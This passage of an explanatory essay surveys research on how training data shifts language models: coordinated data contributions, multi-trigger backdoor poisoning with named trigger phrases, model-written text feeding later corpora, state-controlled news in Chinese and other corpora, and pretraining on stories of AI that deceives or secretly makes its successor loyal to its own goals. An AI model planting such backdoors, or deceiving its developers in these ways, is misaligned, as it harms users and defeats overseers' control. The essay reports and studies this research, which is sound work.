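| Opposes A with 0.4% of the data | 0.50 − 0.40 − 0.05 | about 0.05% |
| Opposes A with 0.5% of the data | 0.50 − 0.50 − 0.05 | about −0.05% |
| Supports A with 0.4% of the data | 0.50 + 0.40 − 0.05 | about 0.85% |

Group A narrowly outweighs the smaller opposing group and is outweighed by the larger one, although its listings are the same in every row. Sellers who add a phrase about wheelbarrows would leave Group A's margin at about 0.45 percent.

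The condition is exact when there are only two labels, but it can be too pessimistic when there are more, because opponents who want different labels are weaker than their combined size suggests. For example, if two groups of 0.4 percent each oppose A but want different labels, the formula subtracts both and gives A no guarantee, even though A still has more data behind its label than either rival.

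Groups that would each fail alone can succeed together. Suppose 100 groups each have 0.01 percent of the data, and ordinary data opposes every signal by 0.05 percent. If all 100 attach the same label to the same signal, they act as one group with 1 percent and easily overcome the opposition. If each group uses its own signal, each is too small to succeed. If they attach different labels to the same signal, they also counteract one another. The calculation does not require the groups to know about each other.

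*Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) gives an earlier and simpler version of the theory, in which the penalty from competition is the product of two factors. The first is how often other groups' data lands on a group's signal, and the second is how much of the other groups' data is aimed at a different label. The penalty is therefore zero if the groups never write about the same thing, even when their aims are opposed, or if they write about the same thing but agree.

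The theory also covers groups that want to break an existing association. This is usually harder than creating a new one, because a group can choose a rare signal for a new association, while all the ordinary data that contain an old association support it. Someone trying to persuade a classifier's owner to stop rewarding a common phrase would face this problem. By analogy, gardeners trying to overturn decades of advice in favour of peat would face it too.

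When Battiloro and colleagues trained real classifiers on simulated and US Census data, success was at least as high as the theory guaranteed in 118 of 120 comparisons. Both exceptions involved a model too simple to represent the pattern in the data well. But the two groups in these tests together held 30 percent of the data, and in more than a quarter of the set-ups the guarantee was too weak to be informative. In a separate simulation with two million records, one group needed 31,000 to 36,000 of them, or 1.6 to 1.8 percent, before the theory guaranteed even 10 percent success. The half-percent example gives such a clean result because it assumes unlimited data.

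A larger dataset helps a group that contributes a constant share of the examples, because the allowance for sampling error shrinks as the number of examples grows. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) concludes that larger platforms may be more vulnerable to collective action. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which a growing corpus dilutes the effect of a fixed number of documents but does not dilute a lean that the new text shares.

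### When different signals collide

Groups can also interfere with each other even when they use different signals. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025) repeated the résumé experiment with two groups, each inserting its own character and aiming for its own job category. In one case, a group's success rate fell from almost 100 percent when it acted alone to nearly 25 percent when the other group acted too.

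The two groups had chosen different characters and different targets, but the classifier's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, treated the characters as identical. The classifier therefore probably received one signal with two competing labels. Without this overlap, the groups should not have affected each other. When the groups were the same size, one did better, and the other needed almost twice as many members to reach its goal.

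When the groups used another pair of characters, which occasionally appeared in ordinary résumés, they helped each other slightly if both were small. When the groups used different characters but wanted the same category, neither lost much. Adding a third group made little difference in one set-up and more in another. Karan and colleagues conclude that organisers would find it hard to predict which combinations will help or hurt.

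Researchers found similar effects in a film recommender, where groups of 10 to 50 users changed their ratings to promote or demote ten films. Two promoting groups helped each other. When one group promoted its films and the other demoted its own selection, each made the other less effective, even though the researchers had built the groups around viewers with very different tastes. The recommender learns one shared set of parameters from all the ratings, so changing some ratings can affect its predictions for other users and films.

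Collisions may be more common in language models, which learn to treat different wordings of an idea alike. One group might praise "peat-free" compost while another criticises "coir-based" compost, a common peat-free kind, without either realising they are arguing about the same product. A language model would connect the two phrases because it had learned what they mean, whereas the tokenizer in the résumé experiment merged two characters by accident.

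The formulas don't transfer to language models, however. A classifier picks one label from a short list, so a tiny positive margin can change its decision completely, whereas a language model's probabilities can shift while the favoured answer stays the same. The theory also assumes that no one belongs to two groups and that each group's data looked like everyone else's before the edits. But people who write about compost are not a random sample of writers, and many of them support several causes. They also don't follow instructions exactly, though *Sync or Sink* (2025) extends the theory to groups with imperfect coordination. It is still plausible that, in language models, agreement on a shared subject adds influence, conflict on it subtracts influence, and unrelated material mostly doesn't change it.

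### Ten changes in one training run

Experiments with language models give some support to the idea that unrelated influences do not interfere with each other. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) describes models fine-tuned with three backdoors at once, triggered by the phrases "James Bond", "Martin King" and "Paris France". Each trigger appeared in about 3 percent of the examples. The backdoors coexisted without weakening one another, and the models' error rate on text without the triggers stayed at about 20 percent.

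*Train Once, Answer All* describes a larger test, in which Sebastian Bordt and Martin Pawelczyk made ten separate changes to the training of one language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They wanted to save money, since running ten experiments in one training run costs about as much as running a single experiment. Their test also shows what happens when ten parties interfere with the same model without coordinating.

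The changes affected 3.7 billion tokens, or 1.8 percent of a 210-billion-token corpus. One added descriptions of invented people and things, another school mathematics problems, and others planted backdoors, leaked test questions or inserted passages for the model to memorise. Most of the changes clearly affected their targets. For example, the finished model answered 25 percent of the questions about the invented facts correctly, and it revealed its prompt much more often when a trigger was present. Five of the experiments repeated earlier studies that had each used a separate training run, and all five reached the same general conclusions.

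The model as a whole hardly changed. On 10,000 questions unrelated to the experiments, it scored 55.15 percent, compared with 55.51 percent for a model trained without them. On a graph, the two models' prediction errors on ordinary text are hard to tell apart throughout training.

To look for interactions, the researchers built what they call a dependence matrix. They took a partly trained model and trained it for a few more steps, with data from just one experiment making up about 1 percent of the text. Then they measured the outcomes of all the experiments, including those whose data they had left out. They repeated this for each experiment in turn. In the resulting grid, each row stands for the data they added and each column for an outcome they measured:

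| Added data | Answers about compost | Answers about chess |
|---|---|---|
| Posts about compost | effect on its own target | spillover |
| Posts about chess | spillover | effect on its own target |
| Both | combined effect | combined effect |

If the posts about chess change the answers about compost, the spillover cell in the compost column will differ from zero. If the two sets of posts strengthen or weaken each other, the bottom row will differ from the effects each had alone. In the real matrix for the ten experiments, all the spillovers were small and statistically insignificant, and the combined effects were close to the separate ones. (The method does not suit the memorisation experiment, so the matrix says little about that one.)

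The same test did find spillovers between benchmarks, the standard question sets researchers use to compare models. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points. Many other pairs of benchmarks also affected each other, and training on all of them together produced larger gains on average than training on each alone. The test can therefore detect reasonably strong dependence, which makes its null result for the ten experiments more convincing.

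Both results make sense if training on one subject mostly affects related subjects. Bordt and Pawelczyk expected this. They chose ten very different interventions, and they warn that experiments aimed at similar behaviours may not be independent. Ten groups of environmental campaigners would have similar aims, so their influences would be more like the benchmarks than like those ten interventions.

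The bottom row matters because a zero in every spillover cell doesn't rule out an interaction. For example, Clarke and colleagues found that poisoned examples could take effect only in combination with clean ones, in both an image classifier and language models. A matrix that compares each experiment alone with all of them together might still miss a strong interaction between two experiments if a third offset it.

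The cautious reading for aggregate drift is that many small, unrelated influences could accumulate in the same model without interfering with one another or affecting its general performance. A developer who tracked only overall scores would have little reason to suspect them.

### One target or many

Whether influences interact also affects how much total change a given amount of text can produce. In the brand experiments, a hundred times as much text less than doubled the effect in the largest model. If each addition of text on one claim has less effect than the last, the same amount of text could have a larger total effect when spread across many claims.

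Suppose that *x* thousand posts in favour of a claim shift a model's answer by 20 × *x*/(*x* + 10) percentage points, a flattening curve like the one that roughly fitted the brand results. If 100,000 posts all support one claim, its answer shifts by 18 points. If the same posts support 100 unrelated claims, with a thousand posts each, each answer shifts by only 1.8 points, but the shifts add up to 182 points. A thousand writers, each with a different cause, could therefore change a model more in total than a thousand writers repeating the same slogan. Writers with different causes are also less likely to cancel each other out, since opponents interfere only where they write about the same thing.

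The total of 182 points consists of 100 changes, each of which might go unnoticed. Most would not alter which answer the model prefers, except where two answers were already close. The argument fails if a model needs a minimum amount of text before it learns anything. If claims with fewer than 5,000 posts had no effect, spreading 100,000 posts over 100 claims would achieve nothing, and the largest total would come from supporting 20 claims with 5,000 posts each. Backdoors and obscure facts have shown such minimums, but it is unclear whether ordinary preferences have them.

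Spillovers could matter much more when the claims express the same attitude. Suppose the 100 claims all favour the greener option, in gardening, heating, travel and so on, and the posts about each claim also shift the answer on every other claim by a tenth of a point in the greener direction. No realistic experiment could detect a shift that small, but 99 of them would add 9.9 points to each answer's own 1.8, for a total shift of 11.7 points. If the spillovers went in random directions, they would typically contribute about one point.

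The calculation is too simple, because spillovers would probably also have diminishing returns, but it shows why a test with ten changes can't establish what would happen with thousands. With ten related claims, the spillovers on each answer would come to 0.9 points, which could easily be mistaken for noise. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of claims, so effects too small to measure in a set of ten could dominate in a set of a thousand if they mostly pushed in the same direction. Such a shift, spread over many subjects, would be a change in the model's values. No experiment has yet measured spillovers between nudges at this scale.

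### Model-written text in later corpora

A contribution may affect training data more than once, because people draft posts with chatbots and some of those posts reach the next corpus. If a model has picked up a slant, the text it helps to write may pass that slant on to later models.

Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, studied this loop in a setting simple enough to solve exactly. It uses an n-gram model, which predicts the next word from counts of which words followed the previous few. In each generation, the model learns from the current corpus, and newly generated text then replaces a fraction of that corpus. Riis separates two forces, drift and selection. Drift here means random change that favours no side, as in population genetics, and is different from aggregate drift.

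Drift comes from sampling. In the simplest version, words do not depend on their neighbours. Suppose a word fills *k* of the *M* positions in a corpus. On average, its share stays the same in the next generation, but the actual share moves up or down by chance. If nothing new comes in from outside, a word that reaches zero can never return. Eventually the word either disappears, with probability 1 − *k*/*M*, or takes over the whole corpus. A word with 5 percent of the positions has a 95 percent chance of disappearing and a 5 percent chance of taking over. Replacing less text per generation slows the process but does not change these odds.

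Riis ran a version that uses the two preceding words on about four million words of Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction. After 12 generations of full replacement, 47 percent of the distinct words remained, but only 21 percent of the distinct three-word sequences did. When a quarter of the text was replaced each generation, 86 percent of the words and 72 percent of the sequences survived. Unusual phrasing disappeared faster than unusual words because a sequence survives only if all its words remain in the right order.

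Chance alone should have little effect on the balance of opinion on well-covered subjects. As a rough illustration, if each document about compost is an independent draw with a 55 percent chance of favouring peat-free, replacing all 10,000 documents with model-written text would typically move the share in favour by about half a percentage point in one generation. With only 100 documents, it would move by about five points. This random drift favours neither side, but it could erase a minority view on an obscure subject even if nobody pushed against it.

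Selection, unlike chance, favours a side. Editors, writers, ranking systems and curation filters affect which drafts reach the public record. In Riis's model, the chance that a continuation appears is its original probability multiplied by its chance of acceptance, then rescaled so that the probabilities add to one. Suppose publishers accept 11 drafts in favour of peat-free compost for every 10 equally good drafts against it. The odds in favour then grow by a tenth in each generation. Ten generations of full replacement raise the share in favour from 55 to 76 percent. Over the same period, chance alone would typically move the share in a set of 10,000 documents by less than two percentage points.

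The criterion for selecting text also affects how much structure survives. In what Riis calls descriptive publication, agents republish text that resembles what is already in the corpus. The corpus then approaches a state in which a short window of words predicts the next word as well as a longer one would. Normative publication applies a standard of quality, correctness or novelty, such as requiring a mathematical proof to be valid, and can preserve patterns that extend beyond the short window. In open-ended prose, Riis notes, the filter may instead reinforce patterns that social or editorial preferences already favour. A standard of quality can therefore protect against the loss of longer patterns without ensuring a balanced range of opinions.

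Riis connects n-grams to modern language models by arguing that any model trained to predict the next token moves towards the proportions in its training text, as far as its design allows. He does not claim that modern models follow n-gram dynamics. Real systems also have post-training, more complicated filters and a supply of new human writing, so his figures describe the direction of these forces better than their size.

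Separate models may also grow more alike when they read one another's text. In *LLM Web Dynamics*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) gave models from Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral a shared pool that began with 20 human posts about cryptocurrencies, split almost evenly among positive, neutral and negative. In each round, every model read a random half of the pool, wrote one sentence about Bitcoin's prospects and added it to the pool. After 60 rounds, a measure of the distance between the models' answers had fallen from about 20 to about 5, and the sentences were nearly identical in meaning.

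By then, 90 percent of the pool was machine-written. But each model was also reading about 100 posts per round instead of 10, and large samples from the same pool resemble one another more than small ones do, so some of the convergence might have occurred with human posts alone. Wang and colleagues used retrieval as a substitute for training because it takes less compute, so the models' parameters never changed. The experiment shows how a shared source of text can make different systems agree, but it can't show whether repeated training would do the same.

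The way a chatbot chooses its words could turn a slight lean into a strong one. Riis points out that a model which samples from its probabilities reproduces the proportions it learned, while one that always picks the most likely continuation drops the alternatives. Suppose human writers favour peat-free compost by 55 to 45, and a chatbot trained on their writing learns this split but always recommends peat-free. If chatbot text makes up a fifth of the next corpus and fresh human text the rest, the share in favour rises to 64 percent. It stays there as long as people keep writing with the same 55 to 45 split and supply four fifths of each new corpus.

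If the other four fifths are instead old text carried over from the previous corpus, the share rises to 64, 71 and 77 percent in successive generations and keeps climbing towards 100. The same would happen, more slowly, if people continued to write but took their opinions from the chatbot.

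## State-controlled news in training data

A government that tells newspapers what to print can fill a corpus with articles that lean the same way, even if nobody involved has thought about language models. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues report six linked studies of this effect. They traced text from Chinese newspapers into training data and trained a small model on it. They then looked for signs of its influence in commercial chatbots, first in Chinese and later in the languages of 37 other countries.

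### Scripted articles and their copies

The Publicity Department of the Chinese Communist Party sends newspapers articles to print. In earlier work, some members of Waight's team estimated that 530,694 articles in party and commercial newspapers between 2012 and 2022 came from central government directives. Waight and colleagues added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of President Xi Jinping, and called the whole collection state-coordinated media. They then searched for its wording in the roughly 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training corpus built from Common Crawl's archives.

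The researchers compared documents by the five-word sequences they share. If two documents each contain 1,000 distinct sequences and have 200 in common, their similarity is 0.2, which was the cut-off for a match. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs just above the cut-off. One judged that in 86 percent of the pairs, one document had copied the other or both had copied a common source. The other assistant judged that this was true of 95 percent.

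About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent. The rate was much higher for documents that mention certain political leaders and institutions, from 3.28 to 23.98 percent depending on the subject. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate. State-coordinated text is therefore a small share of the corpus but a large share of the documents on a few subjects. Its share on those subjects is smaller when measured in words, because most matching documents repeat only parts of a state article.

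The researchers found that matches to state articles outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1. This comparison counts copies of state articles on other sites but not copies of Wikipedia text. When they searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, 0.13 percent of documents matched, which reduces the ratio to about 12 to 1.

Most of the matching text didn't come from the state's own websites. Only 12.2 percent of the matches came from a known government or news site, although the researchers' list of 3,383 news sites probably has gaps. The ten sites with the most matches include several that party or government bodies own, but also a biotechnology company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading novels. Those ten sites together supplied only about 21,400 of the 3.1 million matches. (Some documents have no recorded address, so the real number may be higher.)

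Waight and colleagues suggest two routes into the corpus. Crawlers copy newspapers that had to carry the scripts, and they also copy other pages on the Chinese internet where people have reused the official wording. They think the second route is probably more common. A manufacturer that puts a paragraph about a party congress on its website may only want to look respectable, but the paragraph can still reach a corpus, and no list of state media would include the manufacturer's site.

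The text is hard to filter out because third parties copy it. A developer who blocked every known government and news site would lose a lot of ordinary Chinese news and still keep about 88 percent of the matching documents. The makers of CulturaX had already deduplicated the dataset, and these documents remained. The case falls somewhere between a coordinated campaign and the combined drift of independent writers, because officials chose the direction but many unconnected websites supplied most of the copies.

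### What the models picked up

Commercial developers rarely disclose their training data, so the researchers tested whether models could complete phrases typical of state-coordinated media. They chose 1,000 phrases of 20 words and gave the models the first ten words of each. A phrase counted as memorised if the edits needed to turn the model's ending into the real one came to less than 40 percent of its length. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases. The models did not complete common phrases from other Chinese web pages any more often.

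Political slogans are formulaic, so a model might complete them correctly without having been trained on them. To check this, Waight and colleagues counted the different endings that followed each opening in CulturaX. Only 6 percent of the state openings always had the same ending, compared with 44 percent of the others, so the state phrases should have been harder to predict. The test is good evidence that the models were trained on the wording, but it can't show whether the wording came from a newspaper or the manufacturer's website.

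To measure an effect, the researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, which had seen very little Chinese. They trained separate copies on three kinds of Chinese text:

- scripted news articles
- unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length
- general web pages, with any that resembled state-coordinated media removed

They then trained every copy on the same 6,706 instructions, nearly all in English, so that it could answer questions. For each of 144 questions about China, OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each copy's answer with that of a model trained only on the instructions, and picked the one more favourable to China.

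After training on 6,400 scripted examples, or at most 3.3 million tokens, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent if the training had made no difference. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but by less. The researchers also asked copies trained on 64,000 examples, in Chinese, whether China is an autocracy. The copy trained on scripted news answered that China is a democratic country, while the copy trained on general web pages still called it autocratic.

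The 80 percent figure measures how often one answer beats another, not by how much. If training made every answer only slightly more positive, the model could still win nearly every comparison. GPT-4o also judged each answer separately, and scripted news again raised the share of positive answers more than the other texts did.

The comparison with unscripted news is the best part of the design. Both sets came from state-controlled newspapers and covered similar subjects, so the additional effect of scripted news probably comes from the wording and emphasis of the scripts. However, the match relied on broad topics such as local politics, so the two sets could still describe different events.

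The experiment is weaker evidence of how much state text affects a commercial model. Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2 on the articles at the end of its pretraining, with hardly any other Chinese text to offset their influence. They also kept the learning rate constant, and late examples had a strong effect under that setting in fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that late examples probably have more influence, and they present the experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism. Repeating the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results. Using Chinese instructions instead of English ones weakened the effect.

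### The same question in two languages

The extra training affected answers in Chinese most. It also affected answers in Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, which share some tokens with Chinese. The effect on answers in English was smaller. If commercial models learned from the same kind of text, they should therefore describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English.

To test this, Waight and colleagues asked models the same questions in both languages, then translated the answers so that the judges couldn't tell which language each had come from. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers. When the question was about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese version more favourable 75.3 percent of the time. For other questions, they did so 52.8 percent of the time, which is no different from chance.

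The researchers then tested more models, using a language model to judge the answers. The answer to the Chinese version was more favourable to China in 72.6 percent of comparisons for GPT-3.5, 84.0 percent for GPT-4o, 68.8 percent for Claude Sonnet and 88.2 percent for the larger Claude Opus. Several models also gave answers more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States.

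The same gap appeared with questions from real users, many of them from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers estimate that about 1.7 percent of WildChat's Chinese conversations concern Chinese politics. In about half of those, the user wanted a piece of writing, such as a school essay or work document. Some of that writing presumably ends up online, where it could carry the slant into later training data.

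A developer's choices can matter more than the language of the question. DeepSeek-R1, a model from a Chinese company, was more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99 percent of the questions, and the difference appeared in both languages.

### Thirty-seven other countries

For their last study, Waight and colleagues chose countries that are home to at least 70 percent of the world's speakers of their national language, such as Vietnam, Turkmenistan, Poland and Norway. Control of the media in such a country should affect much of the news in its language. They asked four models 4,941 questions about the countries' politics, each in both the national language and English, and compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' press freedom index.

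Answers in the national language favoured the government more, relative to answers in English, in countries with less press freedom. In the countries with the freest media, they were about as favourable as the English answers or somewhat more critical.

This is a correlation across 37 countries that differ in many other ways. Turkmenistan and Norway, for example, differ in wealth, in how much people publish online and perhaps in how much post-training developers do in their languages. Models might also be more agreeable in languages they know less well. To check, the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same languages, and the relationship with press freedom mostly disappeared. The main result also held with other measures of media freedom and, with one exception, when they replaced English with Spanish or Chinese as the comparison language.

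The correlation also can't show which countries' text causes the difference. A free press publishes a lot of criticism of its own government, so part of the gap could come from negative news in Norwegian rather than praise in Turkmen.

In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) found a related pattern in newer models. GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rated their agreement with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements about the war in Ukraine, in 112 languages. On average they leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but by very different amounts. On a scale where 100 means complete agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements and none with the pro-Russian ones, the lean was 70 points in Ukrainian, 45 in Russian and 27 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. Among 41 donor countries, those whose languages produced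 a stronger lean towards Ukraine tended to give it more aid relative to the size of their economies, with a correlation of about 0.7.

Chupilkin didn't trace these differences to training text, and poor understanding may be a simpler explanation for the results in small languages. A model that understands Sango poorly would tend to give opposing statements similar ratings. That would push the balance towards zero, which in this study looks like sympathy for Russia. Poor understanding is less likely to explain the 25-point gap between Ukrainian and Russian, since both languages have tens of millions of pages in web corpora.

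### Newer models and remaining objections

The *Nature* paper was in review for almost a year and a half, and companies had retired most of the models it covered by the time it appeared. The researchers therefore repeated the phrase test and the language comparisons on current models. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, their article for general readers in Good Authority, reports the same relationship for GPT-5.5 across 38 countries, apparently the original 37 plus China. For current models, the correlation between press freedom and pro-government answers was −0.89. Every current model they tested was also more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

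The newer models completed many more of the state phrases too. Larger models generally memorise more of everything, so this doesn't show that their developers used more state media.

Unlike the original, the repeat leaves out any question that a model refused to answer in either language, according to *Cross-National Audit*, a page on the project's website. This hardly affects the results for GPT-5.5, which refused 2.5 percent of the questions. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6 percent, and if those were the most sensitive ones, the rest don't give a fair picture of the model.

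The language gap may also exist because people who write in Chinese think better of China, with or without scripted news. The training experiment partly supports this explanation, because even general Chinese web pages made Llama 2 more favourable to China. But scripted news had a stronger effect, and censorship also removes criticism from ordinary web pages. Comparing Chinese text with English text therefore can't cleanly separate public opinion from state control.

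English isn't a neutral baseline either. The flyingpenguin blog post *State media control influences LLMs just look at George Washington* objects that the same mechanism applies to American national myths in English-language text. Waight and colleagues would probably accept much of this, since they expect any large institution with enough consistent text to influence models. They also concluded from official vaccination schedules in more than 59 countries that institutions other than state media can shape answers. Repeating the 37-country study with other comparison languages makes it less likely that a slant in English explains the pattern, but it doesn't show what an unslanted answer would be.

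Nobody has trained a commercial model with and without state-coordinated media, so the size of its effect remains unknown. Waight and colleagues say that none of their six studies is decisive alone, but argue that state control is the best explanation for all of them together. They make a strong case that state-coordinated text is in the training data and that such text can shift a model. It is less certain how much of the gap between languages this text explains.

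### When independent publishers leave

The balance of a corpus can also shift because other publishers withdraw from it. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) measured the amount of state media in two open training corpora, FineWeb for English and FineWeb-2 for other languages. The researchers matched web addresses against State Media Monitor, a database of state and public media, and collected 118 million articles in 114 languages, which they call WorldStateMedia.

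In this audit, state media includes public broadcasters such as the BBC as well as outlets such as Russia's RT. State Media Monitor sorts them into seven categories based on funding, ownership and editorial control. Li and colleagues merged the categories into two groups, *controlled* and *independent*. The labels describe who has power over an outlet, not whether an article is propaganda. For example, one sample article from a controlled outlet in South Africa announces an album by the Afrobeats singer Davido.

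Among state media pages in the English crawls, the controlled share rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. Over the same period, state media as a whole fell from 0.36 to 0.19 percent of all pages. Multiplying the two sets of figures shows what happened to each group:

| Share of all English pages | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All state media | 0.36% | 0.19% |
| Controlled outlets | 0.36% × 0.39 ≈ 0.14% | 0.19% × 0.93 ≈ 0.18% |
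| Independent outlets | 0.36% × 0.61 ≈ 0.22% | 0.19% × 0.07 ≈ 0.01% |

Controlled outlets' share of the crawl grew only modestly, while independent public media almost disappeared from it. In a sample of 100 state media pages with the 2013 proportions, 39 would be controlled and 61 independent. Removing 58 of the independent pages would raise the controlled share to 93 percent (39 of 42), even if no one wrote any new articles.

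The controlled share rose in two main steps. In 2016, the number of controlled pages more than doubled while independent pages stayed about the same. The share then stayed mostly between 60 and 70 percent until late 2023, jumped to about 81 percent in early 2024 and reached 93 percent in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the later rise to publishers blocking crawlers. Independent pages fell several-fold, while controlled pages changed much less.

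Each publisher may have had a good reason to leave. News organisations often don't want AI companies to use their work without paying for it. State outlets that exist to spread a message have less reason to object, and Waight and colleagues note that these outlets often don't charge readers either. Together, many separate and defensible decisions to leave shift the balance of the training text toward state outlets.

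The effect on models is probably smaller than the effect on new crawls. Developers can combine many years of crawls, as the Olmo team did, so they still have the older independent articles. They can also buy access to news. The loss should matter most for recent events, which the older crawls can't cover. State media is only a small part of the news, and Li and colleagues did not measure how the balance of private newspapers changed.

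They applied the 2025 labels to every year, even though outlets gain and lose independence. State Media Monitor moved the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America and Radio Free Europe, from independent to controlled in 2025, so the agency's articles from 2013 count as controlled too. Mainly because of this change, the controlled group includes about 9 million American pages, out of 79 million English articles in the dataset.

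With the labels from 2022, the controlled share rises from 33 to 82 percent instead. By the same arithmetic, independent outlets fall from about 0.24 to 0.03 percent of all pages. That is still a sevenfold drop, so the relabelling accounts for only part of the apparent change.

Page counts are also a poor guide to a model's answers. The part of the dataset that Li and colleagues analysed for a case study contained 215,984 English articles from Russia's state-controlled outlets and 4,066 from Ukraine's, or about 53 to 1. One Russian outlet described Crimea as having "rejoined Russia", while a Ukrainian one wrote that Russia had annexed it. Yet the models that Chupilkin tested leaned towards Ukraine in every language. Russia's state-controlled outlets produce only part of the English-language web coverage of the war, and post-training may also affect the answers.

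### State media in small languages

State media makes up a much larger share of the text in some small languages, where each contribution also has more influence because there is less text overall. The table gives Li and colleagues' figures for several languages in FineWeb-2, with Mandarin Chinese for comparison.

| Language | Pages in the corpus | Share from state media | Controlled share of those pages |
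|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 238,000 | 8.3% | 62.8% |
| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 1.2 million | 7.7% | 0% |
| Khmer | 1.6 million | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Māori | 167,000 | 6.8% | 0% |
| Arabic | 62 million | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 636 million | 0.2% | 74.8% |

The corpus contains only about 30,000 Uyghur state media pages, which a newsroom publishing 20 articles a day would produce in about four years. Controlled outlets supply at least 10 percent of all Uyghur pages in the corpus, and the remaining state media pages come from unlabeled outlets. The share is probably higher among pages about politics, as it was in Chinese. But these totals don't show which governments the outlets belong to, and outlets of rival governments could partly cancel each other's influence.

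The low figure for Chinese leaves out state media copied onto other sites, because Li and colleagues counted pages by web address. Waight and colleagues searched for the wording instead and matched 1.64 percent of Chinese documents, about eight times the share Li and colleagues found. The two teams used different corpora and different definitions of state media, so their figures are only roughly comparable. But counting by web address may well miss some copied state media in the other languages too.

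In Māori and Norwegian Nynorsk, all of the state-media text comes from independent public media, so a high share from state media isn't necessarily a sign of government propaganda. These outlets may provide some of the best-edited text available. These languages are also more exposed to publishers' decisions to withdraw their text. If the public outlets that publish in Māori blocked crawlers, as many English-language ones have, a future version of the corpus could lose about 11,000 of its 167,000 Māori pages.

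## Whether values from pretraining survive later training

Novelists, journalists and safety researchers have written a great deal about machines that deceive people or refuse to shut down. They wrote for human readers, but language models train on that writing too. When a developer tells a model that it is an AI assistant, the model may predict the assistant's behaviour partly from what it has read about such machines. Researchers call this worry self-fulfilling misalignment, where *misalignment* means behaving in ways that developers and users don't want. Few of these writers were trying to influence a model, and none wrote more than a tiny part of the text, so this is a very clear case of possible aggregate drift.

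People rarely use base models directly, so a leaning picked up in pretraining, whether from science fiction, state newspapers or gardening blogs, matters in practice only if it survives post-training.

### What people write about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI. One model got ordinary web text. For another, they used a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI, including text about villains such as HAL 9000, cutting about 9 percent of the pretraining data. Other models got ordinary text plus synthetic documents, such as news articles and plot summaries, in which an AI faces a temptation and either resists it or gives in. The synthetic documents usually made up about 1 percent of all tokens.

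The researchers tested the models with 4,174 two-choice questions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the goals its developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The synthetic documents described scenarios from 2,671 of these questions, with roughly 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions had no matching documents. Every model then went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers.

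The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. After post-training, the models answered under an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI | Matched questions, base | Matched, post-trained | Unmatched questions, base | Unmatched, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7 | 33.5 | 39.6 | 31.3 |
| Most AI text removed | 30.9 | 27.7 | 21.7 | 23.1 |
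| Badly behaved AI added throughout | 50.8 | 20.9 | 40.1 | 14.5 |
| Badly behaved AI added at the end | 73.5 | 42.6 | 67.9 | 38.1 |
| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9.2 | 9.3 | 5.9 | 7.1 |
| Well-behaved AI added at the end | 0.9 | 9.4 | 0.6 | 8.7 |

The comparison between ordinary and filtered text gives the best evidence about unintended influence, because real authors wrote the text that was filtered out. Removing it lowered the base model's misaligned choices by 14 points on the matched questions and 18 on the others. After post-training, the gaps were 6 and 8 points, so a little under half the effect remained. That fraction depends heavily on the prompt. About 70 percent of the effect remained when the researchers told the models only "You are an AI assistant", but less than a third remained with no such instruction.

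Filtering out the blocked terms also removed friendly and neutral writing about AI, so the result doesn't show that the dark stories were responsible. The researchers also trained each model only once. A model that picks answers at random scores 50 percent, so the base model trained on ordinary text was not far from guessing, and the rise to 51 percent when badly behaved AI appeared throughout the corpus means little. The rise to 73.5 percent is much harder to dismiss. It came from about a tenth as much synthetic text, placed in a final stage of 1 billion tokens.

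Post-training could even reverse an effect. The model pretrained throughout on text about badly behaved AI made fewer misaligned choices after post-training than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier for later training to target. When the same kind of text came at the end, the model stayed worse than the ordinary one. Someone who measured how much of this text a corpus contained could therefore wrongly predict that the finished chatbot would behave worse.

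The benefits of training on documents about well-behaved AI mostly lasted through post-training, but post-training didn't add to them and partly reversed the strongest ones. The researchers attribute this to their post-training data, whose safety examples dealt mainly with dangerous requests and toxic language, while the test was about deception and power-seeking.

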